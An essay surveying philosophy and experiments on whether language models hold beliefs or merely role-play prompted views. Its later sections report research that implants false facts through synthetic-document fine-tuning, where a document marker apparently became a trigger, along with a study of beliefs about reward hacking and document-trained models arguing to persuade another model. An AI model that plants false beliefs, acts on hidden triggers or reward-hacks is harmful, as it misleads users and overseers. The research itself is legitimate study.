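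Random variation in a model's answers can look like a gap between its values and actions. Suppose a model favours privacy over helpfulness 70% of the time, both when someone asks about its values and when it has to act. Its priorities are the same in both cases, but a single statement and a single choice would conflict 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Researchers can avoid most of this error by averaging over many answers, as Shen and colleagues did with eight versions of each prompt.

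## Are the resulting beliefs held or only performed?

Suppose a model's system prompt includes an instruction to value tradition, and the model later writes to a user, "I believe old institutions work better." The prompt contained no evidence for this, but people believe many things without evidence, so the model might still believe it. It might also be playing a traditionalist, as an actor would. Consistent choices wouldn't show which is true, because a good actor is consistent too. How to tell the two apart depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

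### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with that belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to chatbots. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe beliefs on this view as patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole. The system doesn't need a separate internal state for each belief.

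An interpretationist would need more than one sentence from the model to decide whether it believes that old institutions work better. One user might ask whether a hospital founded in 1850 or one founded in 2015 will have shorter waiting times. Another might ask whether a new charity should join an old federation. If the model keeps favouring the older body, the belief, together with a wish to be accurate, predicts its answers. But the same answers are predicted if the model wants to follow its prompt and believes the prompt calls for a traditionalist's answers. To separate these explanations, the operator could tell the model to ignore the instruction about tradition for one question and give its most accurate forecast. A model with the belief should still favour the older hospital.

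Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who reliably acts, thinks and feels in extraverted ways, whatever their brain is like. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, applies this to the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. The pattern includes conscious experiences, so a system without any would be at best an in-between case. For such systems he defines belief*, with an asterisk, which leaves experience out. A language model believes* a claim P if

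- it consistently asserts P when someone asks about it;
- it often asserts P, or something consistent with it, when P is relevant to another answer;
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- it draws the obvious conclusions from P when they matter to what it is writing;
- it keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence against P.

The tradition model could meet the first four conditions as long as its prompt stays in place, but the fifth is harder to meet. If the operator deletes the prompt and the model stops making the claim, it has changed its answer without learning anything about institutions. Schwitzgebel asks only that the word be good enough for the purpose at hand, so a user who wants to know what advice to expect in this conversation could reasonably say that the model believes* the claim. Someone asking what the model thinks in general could say so only if the model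 still made the claim without the prompt.

Schwitzgebel thought that models in early 2025 were often too erratic to have belief*. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the element two to the right of manganese is iron, then worked out in the same reply that it is cobalt. This objection has since weakened. Smolin and Wilder could predict sixteen kinds of reply from one inferred belief. They conclude that describing early models as having beliefs isn't necessarily productive, but that describing highly capable models this way predicts their behaviour well.

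### Quasi-beliefs and characters

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A model has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing the corresponding belief. Interpretationists define belief the same way, but Chalmers's definition doesn't imply that a quasi-belief is a real belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat if it stores a map of it.

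The tradition model therefore quasi-believes its claim, unless its replies are too erratic to interpret. Chalmers assigns the quasi-belief to the thread, the series of computations that produces one conversation, each taking the conversation so far as input. A second conversation without the prompt is a separate thread, so it can have the opposite quasi-belief without contradiction.

Congdon objects that if a single prompt can reverse a belief, the belief is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context than as a psychological state. Attributing beliefs to each thread, rather than to the whole model, answers part of this objection. A commenter on pauldfr's blog argues similarly that people talk of role-play because they look for one set of beliefs for a whole model, when each conversation has its own agent. But Congdon also describes a change within a thread, in which the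 user tells the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The tradition model's replies would then contain no views about institutions. One could end the exercise and ask about institutions again to check whether the quasi-belief had gone or the model merely had no chance to express it.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues prefer to describe chatbots in terms of role-play. They distinguish the simulator, meaning the underlying model and the procedure that picks each token, from the characters it can play. The simulator has no beliefs, and a character only appears to have them, to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. When users get a chatbot to threaten them, the model is playing another character it learned from human writing, not revealing its true self. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down". On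 this account, the tradition model is like an actor speaking a traditionalist's lines, except that it has no beliefs of its own.

This verdict could change if the model could do more. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan is cautious about ascribing beliefs to simple chatbots because they can't "participate fully in the human language game of truth". A person whose claim is disputed can check it and may change their view. Shanahan also suggests that a longer life and a persistent memory would narrow the gap between role-play and authenticity for needs, desires and selfhood. The tradition model would be a better candidate for belief if it looked up how old and new banks had performed, revised its conclusion when the figures contradicted it, and remembered this the following week. Many AI agents can now search the web and keep notes between sessions, so the case against their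 having beliefs is weaker than it was for the chatbots of 2023.

Illusionists about characters think that users merely project them onto the text, so no character exists to hold a belief. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's defence of this view and argue against the view. Birch argues that because several models may contribute to the replies in one conversation, there is no single thing to identify with the character. Chalmers can accept that several models may contribute because, in his view, a thread is unified by the conversation history that each computation passes to the next.

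*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a middle position. People already talk about models as if they had beliefs, and the paper treats this as a reason to attribute beliefs to them, though other evidence could override it. It urges more caution about consciousness, which is more demanding to attribute. Schwitzgebel's full notion of belief includes experience, which makes it harder to separate belief from consciousness.

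### Looking inside the model

Another way to investigate is to look at what happens inside the model when it makes the claim. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend this because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on models. Researchers can pay people to be honest, for example. Suppose someone announces a probability x for a claim, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real degree of belief is p, they expect to receive

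p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

The slope of this expression in x is 2(p − x), so the expression is highest when x equals p. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for saying 70% and only 75 cents for saying 90%. A model can't collect the money, and we don't know whether it would care about getting paid.

But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them to see how the output changes, and restart the model with no memory of the last attempt. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks statements as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. Such a tag is belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions.

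| Condition | What it requires | A test for the tradition model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag matches the truth on subjects the model knows well | Check it on settled facts, such as which of two universities is older |
| Coherence | Tags on related statements fit together | The probabilities for the claim and its denial should add up to 100% |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the tag works on every subject | A probe trained on chemistry should also work on courts and churches |
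| Use | The tag affects what the model writes | Reversing it should change the model's advice about institutions |

If the model asserted that "old institutions work better" while a tag that met these conditions marked the claim as false, that would be a good reason to deny that the model believes it. If the tag marked the claim as true, and reversing the tag changed the model's advice, that would be a good reason to say the model does believe it. The first result might not change an interpretationist's mind, because interpretationism doesn't require any particular inner state. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both inner representations and dispositions to act, and find the data inconclusive.

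A prompt could plausibly change how a model internally tags a claim, as well as what it says. In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, political personas shifted a model's internal readings on disputed claims but mostly not on ordinary facts, and how well old institutions work is a disputed question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing claims that people of an earlier era believed with claims that were false in that era. A model that had fully become a character from the period should internally treat only the first group as true.

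Some sceptics think this search is pointless because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text.

### What models know about assertion

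The words "I believe" may themselves seem to be some evidence of belief. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something odd about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, yet I can't sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting that it is raining presents me as believing it, and I then deny that I do. The oddness disappears if I am only reading the words aloud.

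Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether twelve models understand that it is odd to assert something and then deny believing it. They gave each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentences), "but that's okay" (harmless) and "but it isn't" (contradictions). The models judged whether a speaker who said each sentence made sense. Overall, they accepted the harmless sentences most often, the contradictions least often and Moore's sentences in between, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences generally didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so they weren't just recognising a memorised phrase.

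In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." Acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentences. The models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reciting it.

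Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what a speaker would say. They described twelve situations that Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. Separately, the model rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. By Bayes' rule, a model that reasons about the speaker should rule out any situation in which it predicted that Robin wouldn't say the sentence. The models often didn't. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but can't bring herself to believe it. For example, she might have read a glass skywalk's inspection reports and still expect to fall. Most models predicted that she would say the skywalk is unsafe and would not say, "It is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when given that second sentence, many of them counted this situation as a possible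 explanation.

Depending on the model family, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled out when they reasoned before answering, and 2% to 34% when they did not. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode were consistent in every situation. In the earlier tests, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Eleven of the twelve models were open models of various sizes, so the largest commercial models may do better.

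The study concerns Robin's beliefs, so it can't show whether a model believes its own assertions. But it does weaken one kind of evidence of belief. If the tradition model never says, "Old institutions work better, but I don't believe it," it may only have learned to avoid an odd sentence. Its prompt may also work like Robin's worksheet. A model reciting a traditionalist's views could sensibly add, when asked, that it doesn't share them.

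### How deeply a model holds a claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to a law of gravity that contradicts basic physics. They tried three methods: a highly persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the parameters that store a fact, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents from a world in which the fact is true. In one of several tests, they asked the model to set aside what it had been taught.

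One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model would use it in tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The prompted models and those trained on documents generally used the false facts in such tasks, but the edited models mostly didn't.

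The researchers next told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on documents usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. The document-trained models were less reliable in defending the most absurd facts. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer barely weakened its beliefs.

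The result for prompted models is a little ambiguous, because telling them to answer from common sense conflicts with their earlier instruction, and they may simply have obeyed the newer one. The debate is better evidence, since it relied on arguments instead of a new instruction.

Finally, the researchers compared how the network represented implanted and known facts. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, both in prompted models and in models trained on documents. The researchers also used a stricter probe, looking for any single direction in the internal activity that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. This probe distinguished most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones that models had learned from documents. Being able to distinguish a falsehood this way doesn't prove that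 the model disbelieves it. For example, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words about surprise, and the probe may have detected that.

By these standards, the tradition model would probably use its claim widely but abandon it under pressure, which would make it a shallow belief at most. Training could make a prompted belief deeper. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that belief in facts outside the training set rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of facts used in training, so going from 100 training facts to 200 would help about as much as going from 200 to 400.

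Training on documents doesn't guarantee a deeply held belief either. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly but often failed to use it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues had put a marker at the start of every document and mixed in ordinary web text to stop models from bringing up the implanted fact everywhere. The later researchers left out both to make the belief easier to use. The marker had apparently become a trigger for the belief, which was partly suppressed when the marker was absent.

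### Depth tests for values

Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, and they acknowledge that they didn't cover normative beliefs, which concern what ought to happen. In the closest attempt to extend the tests, Jose and Stastny adapted them to a value-laden belief about reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. They asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking, checked whether the belief influenced related tasks, and challenged it in debates. They also asked the model to judge examples of its own cheating, once in an interrogation and once as if someone else had done it. Nobody seems to have run the full set of tests on a plain value such as "tradition matters".

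Some of the tests would carry over easily to values. A model that values tradition should take it into account when planning a town's budget, even if nobody mentions tradition. The charter-trained dispatcher from the shipping experiments would have failed a test like this, since it endorsed the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. The internal test is harder to adapt, because a probe is trained on statements known to be true or false, and there is no agreed list of true values. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition has the same problem. It can apply to "old institutions work better" once someone specifies which institutions and what they should do better, but not to the value behind that claim.

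Challenges are also harder to interpret for values than for facts. A model that stops saying cakes bake at 450°F has reverted to its older knowledge, but one that gives up a value after a good argument may have held the value sincerely and changed its mind.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) suggests that models' support for tradition is especially easy to weaken. When models had to make an immediate, binding, high-stakes choice between values, they prioritised security and conformity more and tradition less. When the prompt framed values negatively, all ten models turned against tradition and five other values. But nobody had told these models to value tradition, and a model that criticises a value on request may only be following the request.

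### The problem of perfect role-play

A model that passed all these behavioural tests for its belief about old institutions could still be playing a stubborn traditionalist, since such a character would also apply the belief to distant problems and defend it in a debate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that beliefs implanted through documents are open to the same doubt, because researchers check them in much the same way as any other belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

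One reply is that if two models would behave identically in every possible situation, the distinction between belief and role-play doesn't help anyone predict what either will do. Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument, in which Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who acts and feels the same but has a different inner structure, "schmelieves" it. Anyone buying them birthday presents would want one word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word. Even *Role-Play with Large Language Models* concedes that the distinction starts to look moot once a role-playing agent can affect the world, for example by sending emails.

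The reply doesn't cover everything people might mean by belief. In Schwitzgebel's example, Trina and Jordan have the same feelings as well as the same behaviour. If two models behaved identically but only one had experiences, he would count that difference as relevant to belief, though not to belief*.

It also applies only if the role-play is perfect in every possible situation, and no developer can test them all. Two models might have given the same answers so far for different reasons. One might internally mark "old institutions work better" as true and use that in its answers, while the other might mark it as false and make the claim only because of a prompt to value tradition. We would expect them to answer differently once someone removed the prompt, so the distinction helps predict their behaviour, even if no test has yet revealed a difference.
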